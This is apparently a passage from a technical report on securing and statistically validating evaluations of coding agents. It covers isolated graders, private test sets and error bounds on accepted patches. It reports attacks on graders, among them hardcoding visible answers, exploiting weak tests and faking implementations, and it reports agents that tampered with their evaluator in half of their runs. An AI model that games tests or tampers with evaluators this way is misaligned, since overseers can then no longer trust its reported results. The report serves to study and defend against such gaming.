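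The 98.7% agreement rate omits seven submissions that SplitBench rejected outright because of a conversion mistake. Counting them as disagreements would lower the rate only to 98.2%. A bigger limitation is that both graders use the same tests, so they also agree when those tests accept wrong code.

The conversion agents also wrote 429 attacks on the grading. The native graders accepted 230 of them (54%), which shows how easy those graders are to fool. SplitBench accepted none, but this result is much less informative because the researchers admitted a conversion to the study only if it rejected all its stored attacks.

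A stronger test used Claude Opus 5.5 as an adaptive attacker. It attempted each task twice, once knowing SplitBench's general design and once after reading all the grading code but not the expected answers.

| Result of completed attempts | General design only | All grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed through weak original tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with answers already public | 7 | 5 |
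| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 139 | 168 |

The model's own safeguards stopped another 53 attempts. The instructions told the attacker not to try to escape its container or attack the network controls, so the zeros provide no evidence about those routes. The attacker had no successes in 168 attempts, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at which it would find SplitBench flaws at about 2%. A more persistent attacker might do better.

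### Why weak tests remained

Of the 64 attempts that got through, 47 exploited weak tests in the original benchmark, which are often the easiest route left once tampering is blocked. The conversion rules required each task to keep its original checks, so a check that accepted wrong work before conversion still accepts it when the Oracle applies it.

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checks only that the correct count appears somewhere in the file, so one attempt passed by writing every number below ten million. The native graders also accepted 40 of the 47 attempts and rejected the other seven for unrelated reasons.

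The faked implementations show a different limit, which is that the Oracle can't detect how a program arrived at its answer. One task asked for new statistical functions in a data library. The candidate produced the right values by passing the work to another library that already had those functions.

Comparing SplitBench's 25% attack success rate with the 63.1% that remained after verifier hardening is misleading, because the attackers were different models and the hardening figure comes only from Terminal-Bench, where weak tests are common. When given all the grading code, SplitBench's attacker got through weak tests on 28 of the 68 converted Terminal-Bench tasks (41%), but on only five of the 112 DeepSWE tasks (4%). Most of SplitBench's apparent advantage may therefore come from DeepSWE's better tests.

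SplitBench stops a patch from forging most results but doesn't strengthen the checks. Hardening can do that, but it leaves the verdict exposed to forgery. A team could use both by hardening the tests first and then moving the expected answers out of the agent's reach.

### Protecting the evaluator and the data

Some agents write code to train a machine-learning model and are scored on the model's accuracy on test data, which must not be used in training. An agent can cheat by changing the program that computes the accuracy or by training on the test data. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested protections against both methods on three tasks.

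With no protection, every scripted attempt to tamper with the evaluator or use the test data succeeded. Protecting the evaluator stopped all the tampering but none of the attempts to use the test data. Blocking access to the test data had the opposite result. Only the two protections together stopped both kinds of attack, in 120 runs with each of two language models.

The scripted attacks targeted exactly these two weaknesses, so results of 0% and 100% are expected if the protections worked as built. They don't estimate how often agents cheat. The experiment does show that a secure evaluator doesn't guarantee that the data is safe. Likewise, a coding benchmark that locks its tests can still expose the gold patch in the repository's history.

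Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents they had asked only to improve the score. These agents tampered with the evaluator in half of the runs and never touched the test data. That rate pools two agent set-ups, so one could have tampered in every run and the other in none. Both language models were small and old, which makes the rate a poor guide to current agents. Protecting the evaluator increased the median running time by roughly 25 to 31% in these runs.

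### Who writes the tests

People often write bad tests, and moving them out of the agent's reach doesn't fix them. When OpenAI's reviewers chose the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, they flagged 61.1% of the candidates because their tests might reject valid solutions (cited in *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026).

Having another AI agent write the tests would be cheaper. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task and its environment, but no solution, and asked each to write a program that would accept every valid solution and reject everything else. They then ran these verifiers on hidden examples of correct and incorrect work. On 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, verifiers written by 19 models rejected an average of 90.6% of wrong patches but accepted only 40.2% of correct ones.

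Resistance to attack was almost useless as a measure of verifier quality. On the code tasks, the verifiers from 17 of the 19 models accepted none of the attacks. GPT-5.1 was one of the 17, but its verifiers also accepted none of the correct patches.

A Django task shows how a verifier can pass its author's checks and still be wrong. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier that rejected any patch to a file named `__init__.py`. Nothing in the task forbade such changes, and the reference fix edits ordinary source code in one of these files. The agent tested the verifier on two patches of its own, one correct and one wrong. The verifier classified both correctly, but the correct patch happened to edit a different file. The verifier then rejected all four correct patches in the hidden set, which were the reference fix and superficial variations of it.

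More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake, because the agent would probably have kept editing the permitted file. Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. It also helps explain why false rejections cluster. In the records they analysed for nine models, verifiers that rejected every example for their task produced 88 to 96% of all false rejections. Running each new verifier on a solution its author did not write would catch many of these failures with little extra work.

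### A small example

Suppose the task is to write a function `last(items, n)` that returns the last *n* items of a list. According to the description, the function must return an empty list when *n* is zero, return the whole list when *n* exceeds its length, and leave the original list unchanged.

The agent can see two tests. With the list [4, 7, 9], asking for two items should give [7, 9], and asking for five should give [4, 7, 9]. The verifier holds two hidden tests. Asking for zero items from [4, 7, 9] should give [], and asking for one item from [8, 3, 5, 6] should give [6].

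| Patch | Correct? | Visible tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Returns `items[-n:]`, with a special rule for zero | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| B. Works out the starting position from the list's length | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| C. Returns `items[-n:]` with no special rule | No | Pass | Fail |
| D. Stores the two visible answers and otherwise returns [] | No | Pass | Fail |
| E. Returns the right items but deletes them from the original list | No | Pass | Pass |

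Patch C contains an easy mistake to make. Python treats minus zero as zero, so `items[-0:]` starts at the beginning and returns the whole list. The visible tests don't include a request for zero items, so they don't catch the error. Patch D is deliberate cheating, and it would also pass the hidden tests if the agent could read them and store their answers.

The patches also test the suite, which must accept the known-good variants A and B and reject the known-bad variants C, D and E. If someone added a test that searched the code for a special rule for zero, B would fail although it is correct, and the suite's author would know the new test was too strict. E passes, so the suite also needs a test that checks the original list after the function has run.

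Mutation testing extends this method. A tester makes small changes to correct code, such as removing the special rule for zero, and sees whether any test fails. The tester can also delete one check from the suite and see whether any verdict changes. Here, C would pass without the hidden test for zero, and D would pass without the other hidden test. If deleting a check changes no verdict, either the check is redundant or the collection of bad patches is missing an example.

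Patch E also shows a limit of judging from outside. The Oracle can request the original list from the adapter after the function has run, but a hostile patch that controls the adapter can send back the list it received. The expected answer is the same as the input, so keeping it secret gives no protection.

### Testing real test suites

VerifierBench uses the same approach on a larger scale. Its 222 tasks come with 222 reference solutions, 1,344 valid variants, 2,629 ordinary errors and 798 attacks. The ordinary errors include unfinished work, near misses and patches that break an existing feature.

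Yin and colleagues ran each benchmark's original verifier on these examples and investigated every unexpected verdict. They repeated the runs to find unstable results and checked that the examples would expose a verifier that accepted everything, rejected everything or accepted only the reference solution. They also made 1,410 changes to the verifiers, such as removing a check, and confirmed that the examples revealed every one.

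This process removed 45 of the original 267 tasks because of faults in the verifiers or answer keys. It removed all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes. Improving the tests would not have fixed that, so a check of a test suite has to include the code that turns its output into a verdict.

A suite can pass these checks and still be wrong, because the examples cover only the mistakes that their writers thought of, and people or models still have to decide which examples are valid. Real patches that later turned out to be wrong are especially useful to add, because they have already passed the suite once.

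### What the separation costs

When a verifier rejects a correct patch, the patch goes to a person. Kimi K3's verifiers were the best on VerifierBench's code tasks, accepting 79.5% of correct patches and rejecting 97.5% of wrong ones. If a team submitted 1,000 patches, 300 of them wrong, as in the earlier example, verifiers with these rates would accept about 557 correct patches and at most eight wrong ones. The accepted-error rate would be about 1.3%, compared with 4.5% in that example, but coverage would fall from 66% to 56%.

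The real accepted-error rate would probably be higher, because VerifierBench's wrong patches include unfinished work that is easy to reject, whereas an agent usually submits a patch that looks finished. The false rejections would also be concentrated in some tasks, since a bad verifier tends to reject everything for its task. Human reviewers would therefore see nearly all the work on those tasks and very little on others.

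SplitBench also takes work to maintain. The ABS task alone needs an adapter of about 300 lines and an Oracle of 259, and someone has to update both when the intended behaviour changes. In one converted task, a comment in the Oracle's code that gave away the expected answer survived review, and the attacker found it. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person read every conversion that the team doesn't plan to attack.

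An Oracle can't check some results by comparing outputs. SplitBench excluded 14 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks for reasons like this. Some required a server that keeps running, others needed special system privileges, and four set a speed target. Speed measurements can't be trusted when they come from an environment the candidate controls. Teams whose agents configure servers or improve performance would need a different verifier or a human reviewer for that work.

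## Fresh and private tasks

Isolating the grader well doesn't help if the answer was in the model's training data, so evaluators also need tasks that weren't. They can collect repository issues that appeared after the model's training cutoff, pay experts to write tasks and keep them unpublished, or draw tasks from a company's closed code. Private tasks become less useful as evaluators use them, as well as when they are published.

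### Issues newer than the model

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic pipeline for collecting recent issues. It started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 GitHub projects written mostly in Python. About 153,400 of these were merged pull requests that resolved a single issue and changed the tests. A language model read each project's files and wrote installation instructions, revising them when they failed. The pipeline then ran the tests before and after each fix, as SWE-bench does, which left 21,336 tasks.

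The SWE-rebench leaderboard uses a small selection of these tasks. Its operators run every model five times in the same simple harness and flag results on issues that predate the model's release. By June 2026, the selection had grown to 860 tasks in monthly batches (Andriushchenko, 2026, *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*).

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent to set up each project. Old code often breaks when installed with current packages, so the installer can use only packages that existed when the code was written. The first release of the benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) applies the same dating method to programming-contest problems. These have an exact release date and need no repository, but solving a short puzzle is quite different from maintaining software.

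A recent issue stays uncontaminated only until a model with a later training cutoff is released, and evaluators still have to block web access. The pipeline's main attraction is that it needs little human labour. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues report that 68 experts took about a year to build the 1,632 tasks in another benchmark.

Automatic collection also lets in bad tasks. SWE-rebench replaced human screening with a model trained on human judgements. On 413 examples, the model classified tests as fair or unfair with 67% accuracy, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. It classified issues as clear or unclear with 79% accuracy, which was no better than always giving the more common answer. Unclear issues and unfair tests lower scores, which makes fresh tasks look harder than they are.

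### Tasks written for the test

In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), experts wrote new engineering tasks for existing public repositories. Nobody had published these changes, so a model could not have memorised the solutions or found them online. However, the surrounding code was probably in the model's training data. The released tasks will eventually enter training data too, so 76 others remain unpublished.

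Expert time makes this approach expensive. OpenAI used it for GDPval, a test of professional work that domain experts write and trained reviewers grade, and calls it resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. The expense keeps such benchmarks small. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* has 100 tasks and warns against reading much into gaps of less than about five points between neighbouring models.

Commissioned tasks may also differ from the work an agent will receive, and their tests are new and unproven. One useful check is to run an agent that does nothing. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that program inside a game engine, such an agent passed five of the 113 tasks.

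### A company's own code

A company can build tasks from issues it has already resolved. For each one, it restores the code to the moment before the fix, removes the later history and keeps the tests that came with the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) includes 276 tasks made from startups' private code. It reports scores on these tasks, but the code can't be released for legal reasons.

If the code has never left the company, a model can't have learned the answer in training or find it through a web search. But running a hosted model sends the task to the model's provider, so the contract has to prohibit training on it. Employees also have to screen the tasks. If an agent wrote the original fix, the tests may favour models that write code in the same way.

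In-house tasks are best suited to decisions about in-house work. Jarmak treats the transfer of results from a public single-repository benchmark to a large organisation's code as an assumption to test. For the same reason, one company's results may be a poor guide to how an agent would perform at another.

### Why scores drop on fresh tasks

Models usually do worse on fresh tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run in the same set-up, resolved 43.20% of the older tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of the newer ones in SWE-bench-Live. Badertdinov and colleagues compared seven open models, and all did worse on the fresh tasks. The table shows the five with the highest Verified scores.

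| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

These drops are not a measure of leakage, because engineers had screened the Verified tasks for fairness, while the fresh tasks had only automatic checks. Scores also depend on the size of the fixes. On SWE-bench-Live, Claude solved 48% of tasks whose human fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but less than 10% of those whose fix touched three or more files, so a different mix of fixes could change the overall score considerably.

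The choice of projects explains less of the gap between Claude's scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live. Claude solved 22.96% of the 216 SWE-bench-Live tasks from projects that SWE-bench also used, about half its Verified score. It solved 18.89% of the tasks from other projects. Zhang and colleagues interpret this lower rate as a sign of overfitting, but chance could easily produce a four-point difference in samples of this size.

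Claude's success rate on SWE-bench-Live was roughly level for issues dated from early 2024 to early 2025. The model came out in February 2025, so it could have trained only on the earlier issues. It should have done better on those if having an issue in the training data helped much, so the level rate is evidence against a large benefit from ordinary exposure. The benefit could be greater on Verified, whose tasks and answers have circulated in many copies.

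Models that couldn't have seen any of the tasks provide a better test, because a change in their scores reflects difficulty alone:

estimated leakage = score drop for exposed models − score drop for unexposed models.

SWE-rebench's results for January and for March–April 2025 allow a rough version of this comparison. Four models released before either period scored an average of 1.9 points higher on the later tasks, so the later tasks were apparently no harder. Nine entries for models released after 1 March, which might have been trained on the January tasks, scored an average of 0.1 points lower on the later tasks. That suggests a leakage effect of about two points. But training for some of those models may have ended before January, and two small sets of tasks can easily differ by that much.

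*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) makes a more careful comparison of this kind on LiveCodeBench and estimates a 5.1-point advantage for DeepSeek-V3's March version (95% confidence interval −1.3 to 11.5). The strongest signals came at dates before the model's actual cutoff, so the paper does not claim to have detected leakage.

*OpenGameEval* compares 46 tasks without a public solution with 38 that have one. If newer models had learned the public solutions, they should have improved more on those 38. They improved by one point more, with an interval from five points less to seven points more. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests research rather than code repair, also found no consistent advantage on older tasks once it grouped its 40 tasks by difficulty.

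Leakage is easier to see in LiveCodeBench's original results. An early DeepSeek model scored much lower on problems released after August 2023, and GPT-4o scored lower on problems released after its own cutoff. The drops were mostly on problems from one contest site, LeetCode. Most other models showed no similar drop, which suggests that the later problems weren't simply harder.

Controlled comparisons have found leakage in particular models and sources, but not enough to explain a general drop of 20 points. Most of these comparisons are too imprecise to rule out an effect of five points or more, enough to change a close ranking.

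Recent frontier results don't settle the question. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led in February 2026 with 65.3% on 57 fresh tasks, and the next five models all scored at least 60.9%. The best published score on SWE-bench Verified that month was 80.9%, but it came from a different set-up. With only 57 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 12 points, so even the order of the top six is uncertain.

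### How a private set wears out

A private test can lose its value even if nobody leaks a task. Suppose a team tries 100 variants of its agent, with different prompts, tools or settings, on the same 100 private tasks. Each variant has a true success rate of 50%, and their errors are independent. The standard deviation of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 5 percentage points.

The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 62.5%. The team would measure a 12.5-point improvement when it had made none. On 100 new tasks, the winner would score about 50% again.

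The table gives the expected best score for other numbers of equally good variants.

| Variants tried | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 53.8% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 56.3% |
| 1,000 | 66.2% | 58.1% |

Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the inflation. The inflation is also smaller for real variants of one agent, because they tend to pass and fail the same tasks. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, it falls from 12.5 points to about 6.3. Some variants are also better than others, so the winner's lead usually reflects both skill and luck.

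Inflation can get worse when the team uses each score to design the next variant, because doing so gradually fits the agent to the private tasks. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), using random data that no method could classify with more than 50% accuracy. They chose variables that seemed to predict the class in both the training data and 10,000 separate test examples. The resulting classifier appeared more than 63% accurate on both.

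### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that reveals less information. If a new variant's score beats the best one shown so far by more than a fixed step, such as five points, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise, it shows the old best score again, so developers can't learn from small fluctuations.

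The Ladder guarantees that, with high probability, the score shown is close to the true score of the best variant submitted so far. For *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the error grows no faster than roughly (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, a determined participant can make it grow like √(*k* / *n*). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises the limit on the Ladder's error by about a quarter, but multiplies the error such a participant can cause on an ordinary leaderboard by ten. When Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 submissions from a real competition using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, the rankings barely changed, so hiding small gains seems to do honest participants little harm.

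The guarantee covers only the best score, not every variant's score. It also weakens if one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Teams that share results within a company would cause the same problem.

The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues uses two sets, one that developers can use freely and one that is private. In the main version, called Thresholdout, a program compares a variant's scores on the two sets, adding a little random noise to the comparison. If the scores are close, it returns the development score, so the developers learn only that the two scores are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the private score with some random noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program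 stops answering.

With high probability, every answer is within a chosen distance of the truth until the budget runs out, even if developers base each variant on earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the private set, but the number of times the developers overfit can grow only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out this limit.

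Neither guarantee is much use for a typical coding suite. For 100 submissions, 95% confidence and an error of at most ten points, the Ladder's published bound requires more than 30,000 tasks. Thresholdout's requires about 1.4 million, even with a budget of one. Both methods can work with far less data, and Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use. But a team with 300 tasks can't claim the guarantees.

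The Ladder wouldn't fix the 100-variant example either. With a five-point step, its displayed score would usually end at about 60%. Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can entirely avoid this kind of error, even when all the variants are fixed in advance. The team has to test the winner on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

### Rules for using a private suite

The most useful lesson from both methods is to reveal as little as possible. Ten scores out of 100 have about 10²⁰ possible combinations, each of which could lead the developers to a different agent, compared with only 1,024 for ten yes-or-no answers. With ten rounds of yes-or-no answers, a standard bound shows that about 530 randomly drawn tasks are enough to keep the measured score of every variant tested within ten points of its true score, with 95% confidence. If a team instead lists 100 variants before seeing any results,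 about 415 tasks are enough.

A team can therefore divide its tasks into three sets. Developers use the first freely and see every result. The team uses the second to answer a limited number of questions, such as whether a variant beats the current agent by at least five points. Whoever runs it should log every query, including those from abandoned experiments, because each one gives the team another chance to get a good result by luck. Developers shouldn't see which tasks in this set failed, since that reveals far more than a total.

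The third set is only for the release decision. The team chooses one candidate and writes down the pass mark before running the candidate on the set. If the candidate fails and the team uses the result to improve it, the set is no longer fresh, so the next release decision needs new tasks.

The team should also set retirement dates in advance and retire tasks early if they leak or the query limit is reached. Otherwise, people tend to keep using a familiar test. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite data sets for detecting network intrusions that were obsolete within two years but stayed in use for more than a decade. They compare a good benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things.

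Replacing tasks more often means smaller batches and noisier scores. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that SWE-rebench has moved from small monthly updates to larger ones, such as a batch of 110 tasks covering March to May 2026. The larger batches reduce the margin of error from about 12 points to nine, but the oldest tasks are a couple of months old when the results appear.

Replacing every task at once would make scores from different editions hard to compare. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping a stable set alongside the changing one. It also helps to run an old agent on the new edition. Suppose the old agent scored 60% last year and scores 52% on this year's tasks. A new agent that scores 58% this year is six points better than the old agent, even though its score is two points lower than the old agent's score last year.

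The common tasks get the most exposure, so they should never decide a release on their own. If scores rise on them but not on the fresh tasks, the likely causes are leakage and overfitting. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that models trained on a benchmark's format may do better even on new tasks in that format. Both scores would then rise, making this effect harder to detect.

### The case against private tests

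Outsiders can't inspect a private test. Auditors could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because the tasks were public. A private suite could have just as many broken tasks, and the only people able to find them might have little reason to look. The owner may also gain from the result, as Cursor could from its private benchmark. An owner could choose tasks that suit its product, test its own agent more often than its rivals' or publish only the editions it wins.

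One option is to give the tasks to an independent custodian, which runs every agent under the same rules and publishes the number of attempts each developer made. This deals with much of the conflict of interest, but the custodian needs money and access to the models, and both may come from the companies it tests. Its staff must also be able to find bad tasks.

The owner can also delay publication, keeping the tasks private while they are in use and then releasing them with the tests and all the results. If the owner publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the suite at the start, outsiders can confirm later that nobody changed it. Outsiders can check old results after the release, although they may find a mistake only after people have acted on the score. Companies usually can't publish closed code even then, so an outside auditor would have to examine it under a confidentiality agreement.

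A benchmark can also combine public and private tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* holds back 858 tasks, similar to its public ones, to detect overfitting. Outsiders can see from the public tasks how the benchmark's makers work, but they can't be certain that the private tasks are equally good, because those come from different repositories.

A company deciding what its own agent may do has less need to keep its tasks secret from outsiders, because a misleading score harms the company itself. It still needs someone other than the agent's developers to hold the release set, since the developers usually want the agent to pass.

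## Bounding the error rate of accepted work

An agent can score well by luck, even on fresh tasks with a secure grader. Suppose a verifier accepts ten patches and all ten turn out to be correct. Its observed accepted-error rate is zero, but a verifier with a true rate of 10% would produce the same record 35% of the time. A team that wants to merge code without review therefore needs an upper bound that the true rate probably doesn't exceed, given how many patches people have checked.

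### What a clean record rules out

If a verifier's true accepted-error rate is *e* and its errors are independent, the chance that *N* accepted patches are all correct is (1 − *e*)^*N*. A long clean record would be very unlikely if *e* were high, so it is evidence that *e* is low. To turn this into a bound, choose a small probability *d* of being wrong, often 5%, and solve

(1 − *e*)^*N* = *d*.

The solution is the largest error rate that the record doesn't exclude at confidence 1 − *d*. After ten clean patches, it is 25.9% at 95% confidence. Solving for *N* instead gives the number of clean patches a team needs to exclude a given error rate.

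| Error rate to exclude | Clean patches needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At 95% confidence, the number of patches a team needs to check is roughly three divided by the error rate it wants to bound. Bounding the rate at one in a thousand takes 2,995 patches, which few teams can check by hand.

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use this formula to criticise the common rule of letting an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. Their company makes a tool for restricting what agents do, but the arithmetic is standard. They also warn against reading the 25.9% bound as the chance that the next action fails. If every error rate was equally likely beforehand, that chance is one in 12, or 8.3%. Even a low bound doesn't rule out mistakes over a long run. With a true error rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended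 actions would include about five failures on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.3%.

### The audit of 400 patches

Demanding a perfect record makes it hard for good agents to pass, because one mistake is enough to fail them. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, allows for some errors. If reviewers find *k* wrong patches among *N*, the upper bound is the error rate *u* at which *k* or fewer errors would have probability *d*:

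Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*N*, *i*) *u*^*i* (1 − *u*)^(*N* − *i*) = *d*.

Here C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* patches from *N*. When *k* is zero, only the first term remains and the equation becomes the zero-failure formula.

Suppose a team draws 400 patches at random from those the verifier has accepted, and reviewers find that three are wrong. The observed error rate is 0.75%, and the 95% upper bound is about 1.9%, so the verifier meets a 2% limit but not a 1% limit. A fourth error would have raised the bound to 2.3%, and the verifier would have failed both. The table shows how many patches an audit must include for the verifier to meet each limit.

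| Wrong patches found | Audit size for a 2% limit | Audit size for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 313 | 628 |
| 3 | 386 | 773 |

A larger audit gives a good verifier a better chance of passing. If the error limit is 2%, a verifier with a true error rate of 0.5% has a 47% chance of passing a 149-patch audit that allows no errors, and an 86% chance of passing a 400-patch audit that allows up to three. A verifier with a true error rate just over the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing either audit.

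The 1.9% figure is a one-sided bound, which allows a 5% risk of understating the error rate. Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval instead, which splits that 5% between understating and overstating the rate. The upper end of that interval is 2.2% here, so the same audit would fail the 2% limit. The team has to choose the type of bound and the number of patches before the audit. A team that checks results as they arrive and stops when they look good needs a different calculation.

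Reviewers also have to judge the patches exactly as the verifier accepted them. Taneja and Weber point out that when a person approves each action, a clean record partly reflects the person's interventions, since they may have stopped the bad actions. Such a record can't show what the error rate would be without that person.

### A separate sample for false acceptance

The audit of 400 patches can't bound the false acceptance rate, because it contains none of the wrong patches that the verifier rejected. To bound that rate, the team needs a sample of patches already known to be wrong. If the verifier accepts two of 100 such patches, the 95% upper bound on its false acceptance rate is about 6%.

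This bound can't replace the audit, because the accepted-error rate also depends on the share of incoming patches that are wrong. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct patches and 6.2% of wrong ones (the bound to one decimal place), the accepted-error rate is 2.9% when 30% of incoming patches are wrong and 6.4% when half are. The known-wrong patches also have to resemble the agent's real mistakes.

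Testing a verifier on a small sample of faulty code leaves its miss rate very uncertain. In *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, Rajan (2025) tested a verifier on 71 faulty and 28 correct code samples, mostly written by Claude. The verifier missed 17 of the faulty samples (24%), which gives an upper bound of about 34% on its true miss rate. It also rejected half of the correct samples. The 34% bound may be too low, because Rajan appears to have measured the result on the same samples used to adjust the verifier's settings.

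### Several claims at once

Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of two bounds is wrong can be as high as 10%. To be 95% confident in both, a team can allow each a 2.5% chance of being wrong. This raises the bound on the accepted-error rate from 1.9% to 2.2% and the bound on the false acceptance rate from 6.2% to 7.0%. The audit of 400 patches then fails the 2% limit.

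The shares don't have to be equal. Giving 4.5% to the accepted-error rate and 0.5% to the false acceptance rate produces bounds of just under 2% and about 9%, respectively. But the team must choose the shares before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick whichever split passes.

A gate that opens only when every test passes doesn't need this correction. If one of the true error rates is over its limit, the gate can open only if the test of that rate passes by luck. The chance of that is at most 5%, and adding more tests can't make the gate more likely to open.

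Dividing the allowance for mistaken passes matters when passing any one test unlocks something. Taneja and Weber consider an operator who runs 100 separate tests, one for each combination of resource and type of action, with a 5% allowance on each. If every true error rate were just over its limit, about five tests would pass by mistake, and the chance of at least one mistake would be 99.4%. Dividing the 5% among all 100 tests leaves 0.05% for each. An agent would then need 377 clean trials per test instead of 149 to meet a 2% limit.

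### Choosing which patches to accept

A verifier that fails its audit may still be reliable on some patches, which selective prediction aims to identify. Each patch gets a score, the verifier accepts those that score above a threshold, and people review the rest. The best threshold gives the greatest coverage while keeping the error bound under the limit. The score might come from a reviewing model, the share of extra tests a patch passes, or the probabilities the coding model assigned to its own output.

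Suppose a team has 1,000 patches with correct labels, an error limit of 5% and five thresholds that it chose in advance.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error | 95% bound | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 0.90 | 350 | 7 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| 0.80 | 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| 0.70 | 600 | 24 | 4.0% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| 0.60 | 700 | 42 | 6.0% | 7.7% | 8.4% |

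A team that looked only at observed errors would choose 0.70, but the true error rate at that threshold could well be over 5%. Searching the column of 95% bounds for a threshold that passes isn't valid either, because each bound is reliable only for a threshold fixed in advance. Picking from five thresholds favours one that had few observed errors by chance, just as picking the best of 100 agents on a private test set favoured a lucky agent.

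*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) shows that a threshold can miss its accuracy target on answers that weren't used to choose it. Alves and Vermeersch chose thresholds for several scores and first measured accuracy on the same answers. They then repeated the choice on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth. One score with a threshold set for 97% accuracy reached only 94.2% in this test, so its error rate was nearly twice the intended 3%. Their best score still met its targets, so the size of the problem depends on the score.

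The simplest fix is to choose one threshold on part of the data and compute its bound on the rest, without trying another threshold if that one fails. The disadvantage is that each part contains fewer patches.

Learn-then-Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, uses all the labelled data for every threshold and corrects for the search:

1. For each threshold, it starts from the hypothesis that the true error rate is over the limit.
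2. It calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly at the limit. At 0.80, a 5% error rate would produce 25 errors on average, and the chance of 15 or fewer is about 2%.
3. It applies a correction that keeps the chance of approving even one bad threshold below 5%.
4. From the approved thresholds, it picks the one with the greatest coverage.

One correction divides the 5% allowance equally, which leaves 1% for each of the five thresholds. Only 0.95 and 0.90 pass at this level, so coverage is 35%. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, instead tests the thresholds in a fixed sequence that starts with the strictest, gives each test the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. In the example, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 pass and 0.70 fails, so coverage is 50%.

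Testing thresholds in a fixed sequence doesn't require splitting the 5% among them, because a bad threshold can be chosen only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But the sequence shouldn't start with too strict a threshold. If the first threshold accepted only 40 patches, it would fail the 5% limit even with no errors, and the procedure would stop without approving any threshold.

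*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) applies Learn-then-Test to code. The model declines a task if none of its first few attempts passes the filter, and the statistical guarantee still holds.

### A guarantee on the average

Conformal risk control is another way to choose a threshold. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, use it to decide which actions a phone agent may carry out without asking. Suppose a threshold would have allowed *k* harmful actions among *n* labelled examples. The method picks the loosest threshold for which

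(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the limit.

The extra one in the numerator allows for the next action being harmful. In the patch example, the limit is 3%. A threshold of 0.70 passes because 25/1,001 is 2.5%, and 0.60 fails because 43/1,001 is 4.3%. At 0.70, the team would accept 60% of patches.

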